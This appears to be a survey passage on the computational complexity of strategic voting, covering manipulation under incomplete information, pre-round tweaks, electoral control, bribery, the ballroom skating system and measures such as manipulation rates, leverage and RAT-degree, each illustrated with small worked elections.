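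A voter who knows nothing about the other votes often has no insincere ballot that could help her without risking a worse result. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia proved this for every scoring rule, including plurality, veto and k-approval, when there are m candidates and at least 6(m − 2) other voters, or 18 for five candidates. Under plurality, knowing who is currently winning isn't enough, because her favourite might still be one vote short. But if she knows that a and b have 40 votes each and her favourite c has 5, she can safely switch to whichever of a and b she prefers. Keeping the scores secret therefore protects even rules that are computationally easy to manipulate.

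Voters with access to polls have partial information. Surugue and Destercke's *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) represents a plurality voter's information as a set of probability distributions over the possible scores. Partial rankings are a special case. Under the paper's pessimistic criterion, she changes her vote if her expected gain is at least zero in the worst case and above zero in the best case. If she knows only which scores are possible, this criterion is the same as dominance.

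A voter who can put a probability on her information may accept some risk. Suppose she values c at 2, b at 1 and a at 0, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. She is 90% sure that a and b are tied well ahead of c, in which case she gains 1 by voting for b instead of c. In the other 10% of cases she knows nothing about the scores, and she could lose up to 2 by switching. Her expected gain from switching is at least 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so she votes for b, even though that vote doesn't dominate an honest vote for c.

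### Computing the chances

Manipulation can be hard to compute for a voter who has only probabilities for how others will vote, even when there are few candidates. Conitzer and colleagues showed that, for many rules, the problem facing a weighted coalition with full information can be turned into one facing a single ordinary voter who has only probabilities.

In the earlier veto election, p had 5 vetoes. Manipulators with weights 2, 4 and 6 could elect p, while those with weights 2, 2 and 8 couldn't. We now double all the weights, so that p has 10 vetoes, and replace the three manipulators with blocks of 4, 8 and 12 ordinary voters. Everyone in a block casts the same ballot, and all six rankings are equally likely. One more voter wants p to win, but after the doubling her vote can't affect whether p wins.

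Candidate p wins if the blocks of 4 and 8 veto one rival and the block of 12 vetoes the other, which happens with probability 2/27. With blocks of 4, 4 and 16, p has no chance. To find out whether p has any chance, the voter must solve the same PARTITION problem as in the weighted result. Manipulating veto is therefore NP-hard with three candidates, even though the voter has only six rankings to choose from.

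Her best ballot is easy to find here, even if p's chance of winning is hard to compute, because all her ballots are equally good. Conitzer and colleagues argue that in other elections she may have to choose between making an acceptable candidate certain to win and gambling on p, and then she needs to know p's chance.

Still, the proof relies on large blocks of voters who always vote alike, as members of a party might. If voters choose independently and there are few candidates, she can compute the chances under a scoring rule by adding one voter at a time and tracking the probability of every possible set of scores. She could also simulate 10,000 elections, which would usually estimate p's chance to within one percentage point. The estimate wouldn't distinguish a tiny chance from none, but few decisions depend on that difference.

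The argument doesn't apply to plurality, because weighted manipulation is easy there. But p's chance of winning can still be hard to compute. Conitzer and colleagues prove this hardness for approval voting with weighted votes, and their proof also covers plurality because each ballot in it approves only one candidate. Even when the chance is hard to compute, a voter who wants to elect p should vote for p.

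### An unknown rule

Sometimes voters don't know which rule will be used. Elkind and Erdélyi mention graduate students who rank candidates for a faculty job without knowing how the hiring committee will combine the rankings. In their model, the manipulator has a list of possible rules and wants a ballot that elects p under all of them.

A single voter can use the greedy procedure with only one change. She may put a rival in the next place only if that is safe under every rule on the list. This works for any finite list of rules that meet the conditions of the 1989 theorem, as plurality, veto, k-approval and Bucklin all do. Elkind and Erdélyi also found that the problem is computationally easy for coalitions when every rule on the list is a version of k-approval.

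But an unknown rule can make manipulation impossible. Suppose three voters have cast a > b > c > p, b > p > c > a and a > c > p > b, and a fourth wants p to tie for first place. Under 2-approval, a and b already have 2 points while p and c have 1, so she has to vote p first and c second. Under veto, c is the only candidate no one has vetoed, so she has to put c last. She could manipulate either rule alone, but no ballot works for both, and the greedy procedure detects this as soon as it reaches second place.

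Elkind and Erdélyi had to invent two variants of STV to show that two rules can each be easy to manipulate, yet hard to manipulate when one ballot has to work under both. Each variant has a loophole that lets a voter elect her favourite by ranking three particular candidates in certain positions. The two loopholes require different positions, so a voter who wants her favourite to win under both variants has to manipulate STV itself, which is hard.

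### Adding a pre-round

Conitzer and Sandholm's 2003 paper *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* proposed a small change that makes even plurality hard for a single voter to manipulate. Before the main count, each candidate faces one other head-to-head, and the loser drops out. If the number of candidates is odd, one gets a bye. The original rule then chooses among the survivors, using the same ballots.

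Suppose ten voters have cast the following ballots:

- 3 voters: p > x > y > k > d
- 3 voters: k > y > x > p > d
- 2 voters: x > k > y > p > d
- 2 voters: y > p > x > k > d

In the pre-round, x meets y, k meets d, and p has the bye. An eleventh voter's true ranking is p > y > x > k > d. If she votes honestly, y beats x by 6 votes to 5. The two supporters of x then count for k, who wins the plurality vote with 5 votes to 4 for p and 2 for y. If she swaps x and y on her ballot, x survives instead. The two supporters of y then count for p, who wins with 6 votes to 3 for k and 2 for x.

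Under ordinary plurality only her first place counts, but here her lower places decide who survives the pre-round. Each tied contest doubles her possibilities, so thirty give her more than a billion. The hardness proof again uses a logic puzzle, with a tied contest between x and not-x for every variable. Each clause has its own candidate, who has the same role as k. If none of the clause's items survives the pre-round, their supporters' votes go to the clause candidate, who overtakes p.

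Conitzer and Sandholm proved their results for plurality, Borda, maximin and STV. How hard manipulation becomes depends on when voters learn the pairings:

- If the organisers announce the pairings before the vote, manipulation is NP-complete.
- If they draw the pairings after the vote, it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.
- If drawing and voting alternate, it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe that it is larger than NP.

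The second result offers less protection than it seems to, because in the proof no ballot the manipulator casts can change p's chance of winning. The hard part is computing that chance, which means counting the draws in which every dangerous rival meets somebody who beats them. When drawing and voting alternate, her choices do matter. Half of the variables in the puzzle are set at random and she sets the others, so she has to plan for many possible draws.

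If the pairings were announced in advance, a plurality voter could usually find her best ballot by trying the possibilities. She ranks p first, and the rest of her ranking matters only in contests that are tied without her. Since no candidate is in two contests, she can express any combination of results on one ballot. With 20 candidates, there are at most ten contests and 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check immediately. Few contests in a large election would be tied, too. If 1,000 voters chose between two candidates at random, the candidates would tie about 2.5% of the time.

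#### What the pre-round costs

The pre-round also takes away some of plurality's good properties. Consider seven voters:

- 3 voters: x > y > z > w > d
- 2 voters: w > z > x > y > d
- 2 voters: z > w > x > y > d

Ordinary plurality elects x with three votes. If x meets z in the pre-round, y meets d and w has the bye, z beats x by four votes to three. The votes of x's supporters then go to y, who wins with three votes against two each for w and z, even though all seven voters prefer x to y. If x had met d and y had met z, x would have won. With the pre-round, the rule therefore no longer treats all candidates alike, and it can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

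Adding a pre-round preserves other properties. Under plurality with announced pairings, moving the winner up on a ballot still can't make them lose, because the change doesn't affect contests between other candidates. Conitzer and Walsh add that a rule that always elects a candidate who beats every other head to head still does so with a pre-round.

### Elimination and other hybrids

Elkind and Lipmaa extended the idea in 2005 to hybrids in which one rule eliminates some candidates and another chooses among the rest. Conitzer and colleagues report that many of these hybrids are NP-hard to manipulate even when both component rules are easy to manipulate. In one example from Conitzer and Walsh, two rounds of Borda each remove the lowest-scoring candidate, and Copeland then picks the winner.

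A rule can also be combined with itself by applying it in rounds and eliminating one candidate each time. Doing this with plurality, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, gives STV. In *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012) proved that manipulation by a single voter becomes NP-complete when veto is repeated in this way, with each round removing the candidate with the most last places. Manipulation is also NP-hard under Coombs' rule, which is the same except that it stops once a candidate has a majority of first places.

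In the proof, pairs of candidates repeatedly tie for elimination, and the manipulator's ballot determines which of the two is eliminated. Each choice puts a three-member set into a collection or leaves it out, and p survives only if the chosen sets cover every element exactly once. This requires large, finely balanced elections. With m sets, most of the important candidates in the suggested construction start with more than 16m⁵ last places, which is over 1.6 million when m is 10.

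Elimination doesn't always make manipulation harder. Davies, Narodytska and Walsh constructed an artificial rule that is NP-hard to manipulate but becomes easy to manipulate when it eliminates candidates one at a time. They also cite a result by Coleman and Teague that veto with elimination is easy for weighted coalitions to manipulate when the number of candidates is fixed, whereas ordinary veto is already hard with three candidates.

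Repeated elimination can also make a rule non-monotone, meaning that moving the winner up on a ballot can make them lose. Borda is monotone, but Nanson's and Baldwin's elimination versions of it are not. But these versions always elect a candidate who beats every other head to head, if there is one, and Borda sometimes doesn't.

The protection may still be weak in practice. Conitzer and Walsh report that the branching algorithm for STV, the best-known elimination rule, often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

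## Other attacks on the same rules: control and bribery

Manipulators can change only their own ballots. In *control*, an organiser adds, removes or divides up candidates or voters. In *bribery*, an outsider pays some voters to change their ballots. Both problems can be NP-hard under rules that a coalition of equally weighted voters can easily manipulate, and Bucklin is the clearest example.

### Control by the organiser

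Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced control in 1992. Erdélyi and colleagues count 22 standard types, which come from eleven actions, each with a constructive and a destructive version. The organiser can:

- add candidates from a given list, with or without a limit on their number (two actions)
- delete a limited number of candidates (one)
- add or delete a limited number of voters (two)
- divide the candidates into two groups and hold a first round in one group or in both (four)
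- divide the voters into two groups that each hold a first round (two)

The last two items count each division twice, because tied first-round winners may either all advance ("ties promote") or all drop out ("ties eliminate").

Lin's example of adding voters is the 1971 US constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. Dividing the voters is a simple model of gerrymandering. The Eurovision Song Contest loosely resembles dividing the candidates, because its biggest financial contributors go straight to the final while other countries compete in semi-finals.

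Deleting a losing candidate can change the winner under full Bucklin. Suppose six voters have cast these ballots:

- 3 voters: a > c > b > d
- 2 voters: b > d > c > a
- 1 voter: d > a > c > b

A majority is four ballots. No candidate is ranked first on four ballots, and only a is in the top two on four, so a wins. If the organiser removes b, two ballots become d > c > a. Candidate a is still in the top two on four ballots, but c is now in the top two on five and wins.

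A rule is *resistant* to a type of control if the organiser's problem is NP-hard, *vulnerable* if it is easy, and *immune* if she can never succeed. Erdélyi and colleagues proved that fallback voting is resistant to 20 of the 22 types, all except destructive control by adding voters and by deleting voters. Bucklin has the same two exceptions and is resistant to at least 19 types. Erdélyi and colleagues left the remaining type open, destructive control by dividing the voters when ties promote.

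The two exceptions are easy because the organiser needs only one rival to keep the unwanted candidate from winning. She can check each rival in turn, choosing the voters who help that rival most.

Plurality is resistant to all 14 types of control that involve candidates but vulnerable to six of the eight that involve voters. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) shows that four of these six are adding and deleting voters, each for both aims. The other two are dividing the voters, again for both aims, when tied winners are eliminated. *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2017) settled the remaining cases for veto. Control by dividing candidates or voters is also hard under veto, except when the organiser divides the voters and tied winners are eliminated.

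### Choosing from a pool of ballots

Adding voters looks much like coalitional manipulation because both add ballots to an election. But as Erdélyi and colleagues point out, the organiser has to choose from a given pool of voters, while manipulators can cast any ballots they like.

A small election under 3-veto, where each voter vetoes three candidates, shows the difference. One voter has vetoed p and two minor candidates, and the rivals a, b, c, d, e and f have no vetoes. The organiser may add two voters. To make p a co-winner, she needs at least one veto against each of the six rivals. Two ballots contain six vetoes, so the two added voters must not veto any of the same candidates.

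Suppose the pool contains four voters, who veto {a, b, c}, {c, d, e}, {b, e, f} and {d, e, f}. The organiser succeeds by adding the first and the last. If the last voter vetoes {a, d, f} instead, every two ballots in the pool share a rival, and she fails. Two manipulators would succeed in either case, because they could cast the six vetoes they need by writing {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} on their own ballots.

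With 3t rivals and t voters to add, the organiser has to find t three-member sets in the pool that together contain every rival exactly once. This is the exact covering problem used in the hardness proof for Copeland, so adding voters under 3-veto is NP-hard.

The problem becomes easy with pairs instead of triples. Under 2-veto, we can draw each rival as a point and each useful ballot as a line between two points. The organiser needs a small set of lines that touches every point often enough, and known matching algorithms find one in polynomial time. Under k-approval, a useful ballot approves p and k − 1 rivals, so it contains a pair of rivals when k = 3 and a triple when k = 4. Lin showed that control by adding voters is easy for k = 3 and NP-complete for k = 4.

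*A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2014) extends the classification to scoring rules whose point lists grow by one value with each new candidate. Control by adding voters is easy for k-approval up to k = 3, k-veto up to k = 2, rules that give points only to the top two places, and one hybrid of plurality and veto. It is NP-complete for all other rules in this class.

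Even under plurality, choosing which candidates to add can be a covering problem. Suppose the organiser wants to help p, who has n votes, while each of n rivals has n + 1. One supporter of each rival would switch to any of several possible newcomers, and all the other voters will stay with their first choice. The newcomers can take at most n votes in total, so none of them can overtake p. But p becomes a co-winner only if all n of these supporters switch. When the organiser may add only a limited number of newcomers, she has to solve the NP-complete hitting set problem, which is to choose a few elements so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them.

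*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025) reports a result by Brelsford that control by adding candidates under plurality is hard even to approximate, whether the aim is to make a candidate win or to stop one from winning.

The table gives the constructive results for equally weighted votes and an unbounded number of candidates. Most come from Lin. The last column gives the results for bribery, discussed later, where the attacker may change a limited number of ballots.

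| Rule | Manipulate | Add voters | Delete voters | Add or delete candidates | Bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 2-approval | easy | easy | easy | hard | easy |
| 3-approval | easy | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| k-approval, k ≥ 4 | easy | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Veto, 2-veto | easy | easy | easy | hard | easy |
| 3-veto | easy | hard | easy | hard | easy |
| k-veto, k ≥ 4 | easy | hard | hard | hard | hard |
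| Bucklin, fallback | easy | hard | hard | hard | hard |

Deleting voters under k-approval becomes hard at the same k as adding voters under k-veto, because each deleted or added ballot lowers k candidates by one point relative to the rest.

Control can be easier than manipulation. When votes have different weights, manipulating veto is NP-complete with three candidates, but adding or deleting voters is easy. Each manipulator can veto either rival of the coalition's preferred candidate, so the coalition has to work out how to divide its weight between the two. The voters an organiser can add already have fixed vetoes, so for each rival who needs more vetoes, the organiser can just add the heaviest voters who veto that rival.

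### Bribery

*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2009) began the study of bribery. In the basic problem, the briber may rewrite up to a given number of ballots. In a priced version, each voter has a price and the briber has a budget.

Under plurality with equal votes and equal prices, the briber repeatedly takes a vote from a current winner and gives it to p. With weights, she must also choose between buying a current winner's voters and buying the heaviest voters. Suppose a has two voters of weight 4, b has one of weight 5 and p has one of weight 2, and the briber can buy only one voter. If she buys the voter of weight 5, p has 7 and loses to a, who has 8. If she buys one of a's voters instead, p wins with 6 against 5 for b and 4 for a.

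The briber can still find the best bribe quickly by trying different limits on the rivals' final scores. For each limit, she bribes the heaviest supporters of every rival above it until that rival's score is within the limit, then uses any remaining bribes on the heaviest voters left. She needs to check only polynomially many limits. A similar method works when voters have different prices but equal weights.

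With both prices and weights, plurality bribery becomes NP-complete even with two candidates. Suppose all voters support c, the briber prefers p, and each voter's price equals her weight. If the weights are 1, 2 and 3, a briber with a budget of 3 can buy half the total weight and make p tie with c. If the weights are 1, 1 and 4, the same budget buys at most 2 of the total weight of 6, so p loses. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that the problem is easy when either the prices or the weights are small numbers.

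#### Where bribery is hard and manipulation is easy

Under 3-approval, suppose that each of six rivals leads p by three points and the briber may change two ballots. She can gain p at most two points, so every rival must also lose at least one. Two ballots contain six approvals, so she has to find two that together approve all six rivals. She can then change both to approve p and two harmless candidates, and p ties for first place. Finding two such ballots is the same covering problem the organiser faced under 3-veto.

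If the briber knew which two ballots she could change, the counting test for coalitions would give the answer immediately. Bribery is harder because she also has to choose whom to bribe. This example adapts the proof by Faliszewski and colleagues for approval voting, where bribery is NP-complete even though manipulators only have to approve p.

The difficulty of bribery depends on how many ballots the briber can change and what she pays for. With 1,000 voters and three bribes, there are about 166 million groups of three voters to try, and a computer can run the counting test on each. If she pays for each approval she adds or removes instead of for a whole ballot, bribery under approval voting becomes easy, because she can deal with each candidate separately.

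When voters have prices, bribery is at least as hard as manipulation under any rule. If every manipulator has a price of 0, every other voter has a price of 1, and the budget is 0, the briber can change only the manipulators' ballots, so her problem is the same as theirs.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023), in *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery*, settled the last open cases of priced bribery for k-approval and k-veto with equal weights. They showed that the problem is easy for 2-veto, correcting a claim in an earlier paper that it was NP-complete. They also showed that it is NP-complete for 3-veto, even though bribery without prices is easy under that rule.

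Weighted bribery without prices is hard for the same rules as weighted manipulation. It is easy for plurality, but NP-complete for veto with three or more candidates and for k-approval with 1 < k < m.

Faliszewski and colleagues found that constructive bribery under Bucklin and fallback is NP-complete even when all votes have equal weight and price, while destructive bribery is easy even when weights and prices differ. If the briber has to pay for each swap of two neighbouring candidates on a ballot, both problems are NP-complete. Under fallback, she might instead pay voters to add p to the end of their list of approved candidates. That problem is easy when votes have equal weight and NP-complete when they are weighted.

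### The skating system

Judges at ballroom competitions use a close relative of Bucklin called the skating system. In a final, each judge ranks all the couples in each dance. In *Skating System Unveiled*, Horn, Nüsken and colleagues (2025) turned the method for finding the winner of one dance into a voting rule and studied its resistance to attack.

The rule first finds the full Bucklin winners. If there are several, it adds up each winner's positions on the ballots that count for that candidate at the deciding depth, and keeps those with the lowest sum. If there is still a tie, the count moves one place deeper with only the tied candidates.

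For example, four judges might vote a > b > c, b > a > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Three judges rank a in their top two, and three rank b there, so a and b tie under Bucklin. The skating system breaks the tie by adding up each candidate's places on those three ballots. The sum is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for a and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for b, so b wins.

Horn and colleagues found the same pattern as for Bucklin in every case they settled:

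- Weighted coalitional manipulation is NP-complete with four candidates when the aim is constructive, and easy when it is destructive.
- Control by deleting candidates is NP-complete for both aims.
- Control by adding voters is NP-complete when the aim is constructive, and easy when it is destructive.

They left bribery for future work. They also left open constructive manipulation with equally weighted votes, both by coalitions and by a single voter. The single-voter case appears easy, because moving a candidate up on a ballot can only improve the candidate's depth, number of ballots or sum of places, compared in that order. The rule therefore seems to meet the conditions of the 1989 theorem, so the greedy procedure should work.

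The hardness results matter little in a ballroom final, which normally has at most six couples. An organiser who wanted a particular couple to win would have at most 32 sets of other couples to consider removing, including the empty set.

### Counting resistances

Erdélyi and colleagues described fallback voting's 20 resistances as the broadest then known for a natural rule whose winner is quick to compute. Plurality has 16 and approval voting only four. But approval voting is also immune to nine types of control, which the count of resistances leaves out even though immunity protects an election better than NP-hardness does. For instance, adding a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' approvals, so it can never turn a loser into a winner.

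The count also depends on how researchers divide up the attacks. Fourteen of the 22 types involve candidates, and plurality is resistant to all of them, so it scores well even though an organiser can easily work out which voters to add or turn away. The list includes adding candidates with a limit and without one as separate types, but it omits replacing voters, which Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra studied.

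Some of these control types are the same problem. There are 44 types if the co-winner and unique-winner standards are counted separately, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* notes that seven pairs of them coincide under every voting rule. Maushagen and Rothe mention one such pair from the list of 22. When control is destructive and a first-round tie eliminates the tied candidates, it makes no difference whether one group of candidates holds a first round or both do. Fallback's 20 resistances therefore count one problem twice. *Axiomatic Tools* also studied seven specific rules, including Bucklin and fallback, and found 64 new coincidences that hold under particular rules.

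All these resistances are worst-case results, which Erdélyi and colleagues call "at best an indication of security". They have stronger evidence for some types of control. For example, when the organiser may delete up to k candidates under Bucklin, probably no algorithm has a running time that is a fixed power of the election's size times a factor that depends only on k. The exponent would have to grow with k, as it does when she tries every set of k candidates. But if she may delete three of 20 candidates and wants to keep p, she has only 969 sets of three to try.

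## How often manipulation is possible and how much it gains

Being able to compute her best false ballot quickly helps a voter only if some false ballot would get her a better result. Researchers have therefore also compared voting rules by how often a coalition could succeed, how many honest votes a false ballot can replace, and how much a voter has to know to benefit from lying.

### How often a coalition could succeed

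In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, François Durand counts an election as manipulable if a group of voters of any size could change their ballots and elect any candidate they all prefer to the winner under honest voting. A rule's manipulation rate is the share of elections that are manipulable.

Under impartial culture, where all rankings are equally likely, this rate approaches 100% for many rules as the electorate grows, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Durand instead uses *perturbed culture*, a model from 1967. Each voter has the reference ranking 1 > 2 > … > m with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. A larger θ gives candidate 1 a bigger advantage. Durand proved that each standard rule has a threshold value of θ. In large electorates, almost every election is manipulable below the threshold, and almost none is above it.

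Suppose there are four candidates and 1,200 voters, and θ is 1/4. On average, 300 voters get the reference ranking directly and the other 900 choose at random.

Under plurality, candidate 1 has 300 + 225 = 525 first places. Half of the 900 voters prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1, but even if all 450 of them vote for 2, candidate 1 still wins. In general, the coalition's share is (1 − θ)/2 and candidate 1's share is θ + (1 − θ)/m. The two shares are equal when θ = (m − 2)/(3m − 2), which is 1/5 for four candidates.

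**Bucklin.** Candidate 1's 525 first places fall short of a majority, so the count goes on to second places, where 1 and 2 are about level on 750. Suppose 1 is slightly ahead. The 450 voters who prefer 2 can rank 2 first and 1 last, and split their second places between 3 and 4. Candidate 2 then has 825 ballots at depth two and 1 has 675, while 3 and 4 have 450 each. If 2 is the honest winner instead, the 750 voters who prefer 1 can all rank 1 first and elect 1 immediately. Manipulation stops working only when candidate 1 has an honest majority of first places, because those voters have no reason to change their ballots. This gives the threshold (m − 2)/(2m − 2), or 1/3 for four candidates. (Durand's proof has the whole coalition rank candidate m second. With four candidates and θ below 1/7, that would elect candidate 4, but sharing out the second places repairs the argument.)

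Under veto, the threshold is 1, so large elections are almost always manipulable however popular the reference ranking is. The 300 reference voters all veto candidate 4, so candidates 1, 2 and 3 have about 225 vetoes each. If 1 wins, the 450 voters who prefer 2 to the winner need about 225 of their vetoes to bring 1 level with 2 and about 113 to bring 3 level, which leaves more than 100 to spare. As θ rises, the coalition and the number of vetoes it needs shrink in the same proportion.

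Durand doesn't cover k-approval, but the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1 for 2-approval with four candidates. The reference voters approve both candidates 1 and 2, so they finish almost level. The voters who prefer the loser of the two can then withdraw their approvals from the winner and share them between candidates 3 and 4.

| Rule | Threshold for m candidates | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
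| STV | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze | 1/7 | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 20% | 29% |
| Black | 1/4 | 25% | 25% |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 33% | 44% |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 40% | 73% |
| Veto | 1 | 100% | 100% |

STV's threshold is zero because of what Durand calls a *super Condorcet winner*, a candidate c who has more than an average share of first places in every group of remaining candidates that includes c. Suppose a coalition wants to elect d instead. While d is still in the race, the voters who rank c first among the remaining candidates prefer c to d and won't join the coalition. So c stays above average and can't be eliminated before d. In a large electorate, any extra support for the reference ranking, however small, almost always makes candidate 1 such a winner.

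### Real ballots

Durand compared these predictions with two collections of real preferences. The Netflix collection has 11,215 elections built from 2,243 sets of ratings, each election with between 1,000 and about 92,000 voters. The FairVote collection has 10,044 elections built from 162 political elections, each with up to about 299,000 voters. Elections in both collections have three to eleven candidates. Random noise breaks ties between equal ratings in the Netflix data and completes unfinished rankings in the FairVote data, so many of the elections are variants of one another.

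The FairVote elections were much less manipulable, but the order of the rules was nearly the same in both collections. With five candidates, that order closely matched the order of the thresholds. STV's manipulation rate in the Netflix data stayed below 12% for every number of candidates. Plurality was level with maximin at three candidates but became clearly worse than maximin as candidates were added, as the formulas predict.

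Bucklin fits the model less well. Compared with the other rules, it was more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less manipulable than predicted with more. Veto's rate was close to the maximum with five or more candidates, as the model predicts, but with fewer candidates veto was less manipulable than predicted. Its rates were also almost the same as those of the Kim–Roush rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with more vetoes than average, even though the thresholds for these two rules are far apart, at 1/2 and 1 with four candidates.

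Durand attributes these errors to the lower places of the reference ranking. In the model, candidate m gets more last places than the others, who all get equal shares, and candidate 2 gets the most second places. In real elections, a popular candidate probably also gets more second places and fewer last places than most rivals. The thresholds for veto and Bucklin are therefore less reliable than the one for plurality, which uses only first places.

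### The size of the coalition

In the Bucklin example, 450 of 1,200 voters had to coordinate their ballots while nobody else reacted. This election adds as much to a manipulation rate as one where a single voter could change the result.

Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, limits the number of manipulators to B. For many standard rules under impartial culture, the probability that such a coalition can succeed is of the order of

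min(B/√n, 1),

where n is the number of voters. In other words, the probability lies between two fixed multiples of this expression. With 10,000 voters, √n is 100, so ten manipulators have roughly ten times the chance of one, and a coalition of about 100 has a substantial chance. If the electorate grows fourfold, a small coalition of the same size has about half the chance. To keep its chance as the electorate grows, a coalition has to grow in proportion to √n.

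This fits the earlier results on coalitions much smaller or much larger than √n. But as Durand points out, it can't be used to rank the rules, because the same expression applies to all of them.

### How many honest votes a lie is worth

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares lying with bringing like-minded people to the polls. A rule's *manipulation leverage* is the smallest number k such that adding k or more honest copies of a voter's ballot always gives her a result at least as good as her best lie. The definition says "or more" because under rules such as STV, extra honest votes can hurt the people who cast them.

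Under plurality with n voters, the leverage is (n − 1)/2, rounded up. Suppose one of nine voters ranks a > b > c, four vote for b and four vote for c, and ties favor c over b and b over a. If she votes honestly, c wins. If she votes for b, b wins by five to four. Adding three copies of her honest vote produces a three-way tie at four votes each, which c wins. Adding a fourth makes a the winner with five votes.

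Borda's leverage is m − 2, however many voters there are. Take two candidates x and y, and suppose the voter prefers x. Her honest ballot already gives x at least one point more than y, and no ballot can give x more than m − 1 points more. A lie can therefore improve x's position by at most m − 2 points, while each honest copy improves it by at least one. (The full proof also deals with ties and other candidates.)

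STV has a leverage of n − 1. An example by Berker and colleagues looks like this with 13 voters:

- 1 voter: a > b > c > d
- 1 voter: d > a > b > c
- 3 voters: b > c > d > a
- 3 voters: c > d > a > b
- 5 voters: d > c > b > a

d wins under both Borda and STV. If the first voter votes c > a > b > d, c wins under both rules. Two extra honest copies of her ballot would also elect c under Borda. Under STV, an unlucky tie-break can keep d winning until she has twelve extra copies, which give her favourite, a, a majority.

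#### Veto and k-approval

For any scoring rule that gives the first two places the same number of points, no number of honest copies of a voter is always enough to match what that voter can gain by manipulating. This covers k-approval with k ≥ 2 and, with at least three candidates, veto. Suppose five voters all rank a > b > c under veto, and ties go to b. All five veto c, so a and b tie with no vetoes and b wins, although everyone prefers a. If one voter vetoes b instead, a wins. Adding honest voters with the same ranking only adds vetoes against c, so b still wins however many are added.

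The value is infinite as much because honest voting achieves so little here as because manipulation gains so much. Even voters who all share the same favourite can't be sure of electing it by voting honestly.

#### Bucklin

Two of Berker and colleagues' general bounds apply to Bucklin, though they don't mention it. If a rule always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, its leverage is at most n − 1, because with that many copies the voter's favourite has a majority. When n is odd and the rule treats all voters alike, the leverage is also at least (n − 1)/2. Both versions of Bucklin meet these conditions, since a candidate with a majority of first places wins alone at depth one.

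A small election shows that full Bucklin reaches the upper bound. Five voters cast these ballots, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet:

- 1 voter: a > b > c > d
- 2 voters: b > a > c > d
- 1 voter: c > b > a > d
- 1 voter: d > c > b > a

No candidate has three first places, so the count goes to depth two, where b beats a by four ballots to three. If the first voter votes a > d > c > b, a and b tie on three and a wins. Adding copies of her honest ballot helps a and b equally at depth two. With three extra copies, a has four of eight first places, which isn't a majority, and b still wins by seven to six at depth two. She needs four copies, or n − 1, to make a win. The same pattern works for every odd number of voters from three up, and a similar one works for simplified Bucklin. By this measure, a lie can be worth about twice as many honest votes under Bucklin as under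 plurality.

#### What leverage can and can't compare

Berker and colleagues also proved that Borda is the best possible rule in one sense. If a rule treats all voters alike and lets every candidate win in some election, any single number of copies that is enough for every size of electorate must be at least m − 2. With few voters and many candidates, though, plurality's leverage is lower than Borda's.

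A limit on the number of copies that doesn't depend on n matters when every voter has the same choice between lying and getting extra copies of an honest vote. Under Borda, if each honest voter gets m − 2 extra copies, nobody can do better by lying, whatever the others do. Under plurality, Bucklin or STV, no number of copies guarantees this. Suppose three voters have the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, and each gets k extra copies for voting honestly. Some candidate must win, say c. The first voter can then give up her copies and vote b > c > a. That ranking now has k + 2 of the 2k + 3 votes, a majority, so b wins, which she prefers to c.

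Calculating leverage requires no assumptions about how people vote or how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. But leverage describes the worst possible election, and the examples above all depend on ties or margins of a vote or two. A rule can have high leverage even if a voter almost never has a chance to manipulate it.

### How much a voter has to know

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, consider a voter who takes no risks. She knows some of the other ballots exactly and nothing about the rest. She will lie only if her false ballot is a dominating manipulation, meaning it can help her but never hurt her. The *RAT-degree* (for "risk-avoiding truthfulness") is the smallest number of known ballots that can make such a lie possible. A higher number means the rule is harder to manipulate safely.

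Under plurality with an even number of voters n, where n is at least six, a voter must know at least n/2 + 1 of the other ballots to have a manipulation that might help her and cannot hurt her. Suppose there are 100 voters, and a voter with the ranking a > b > c knows 51 of the other ballots, 50 for c and one for b. Even with her vote, a can get at most 49 votes, so she loses nothing by voting for b instead. If all 48 voters whose ballots she doesn't know choose b, her vote puts b in a tie with c at 50.

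Under veto, with n voters and m candidates, a voter needs to know roughly n/m of the ballots to manipulate safely. With 100 voters and five candidates, suppose she knows that 21 people have vetoed e, the candidate she likes least. The other 79 ballots, including hers, can't give each of the remaining four candidates 20 vetoes, so at least one will finish with fewer than e. Since e can't win, she can safely veto her second-worst candidate instead. Hartman and colleagues proved that the number of ballots she needs to know in this case is between 19 and 21, compared with 51 for plurality. For every other scoring rule, including k-approval and Borda, the number lies roughly between n/m and n/2.

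They don't cover Bucklin, but under the full Bucklin rule, knowing just over half of all the ballots can be enough to manipulate safely. If all the known ballots have a and b in the top two places, in either order, nobody else can win. A voter who ranks a > b can then safely move b to the bottom, which helps a if the two are close at depth two. Fewer known ballots might be enough in other elections.

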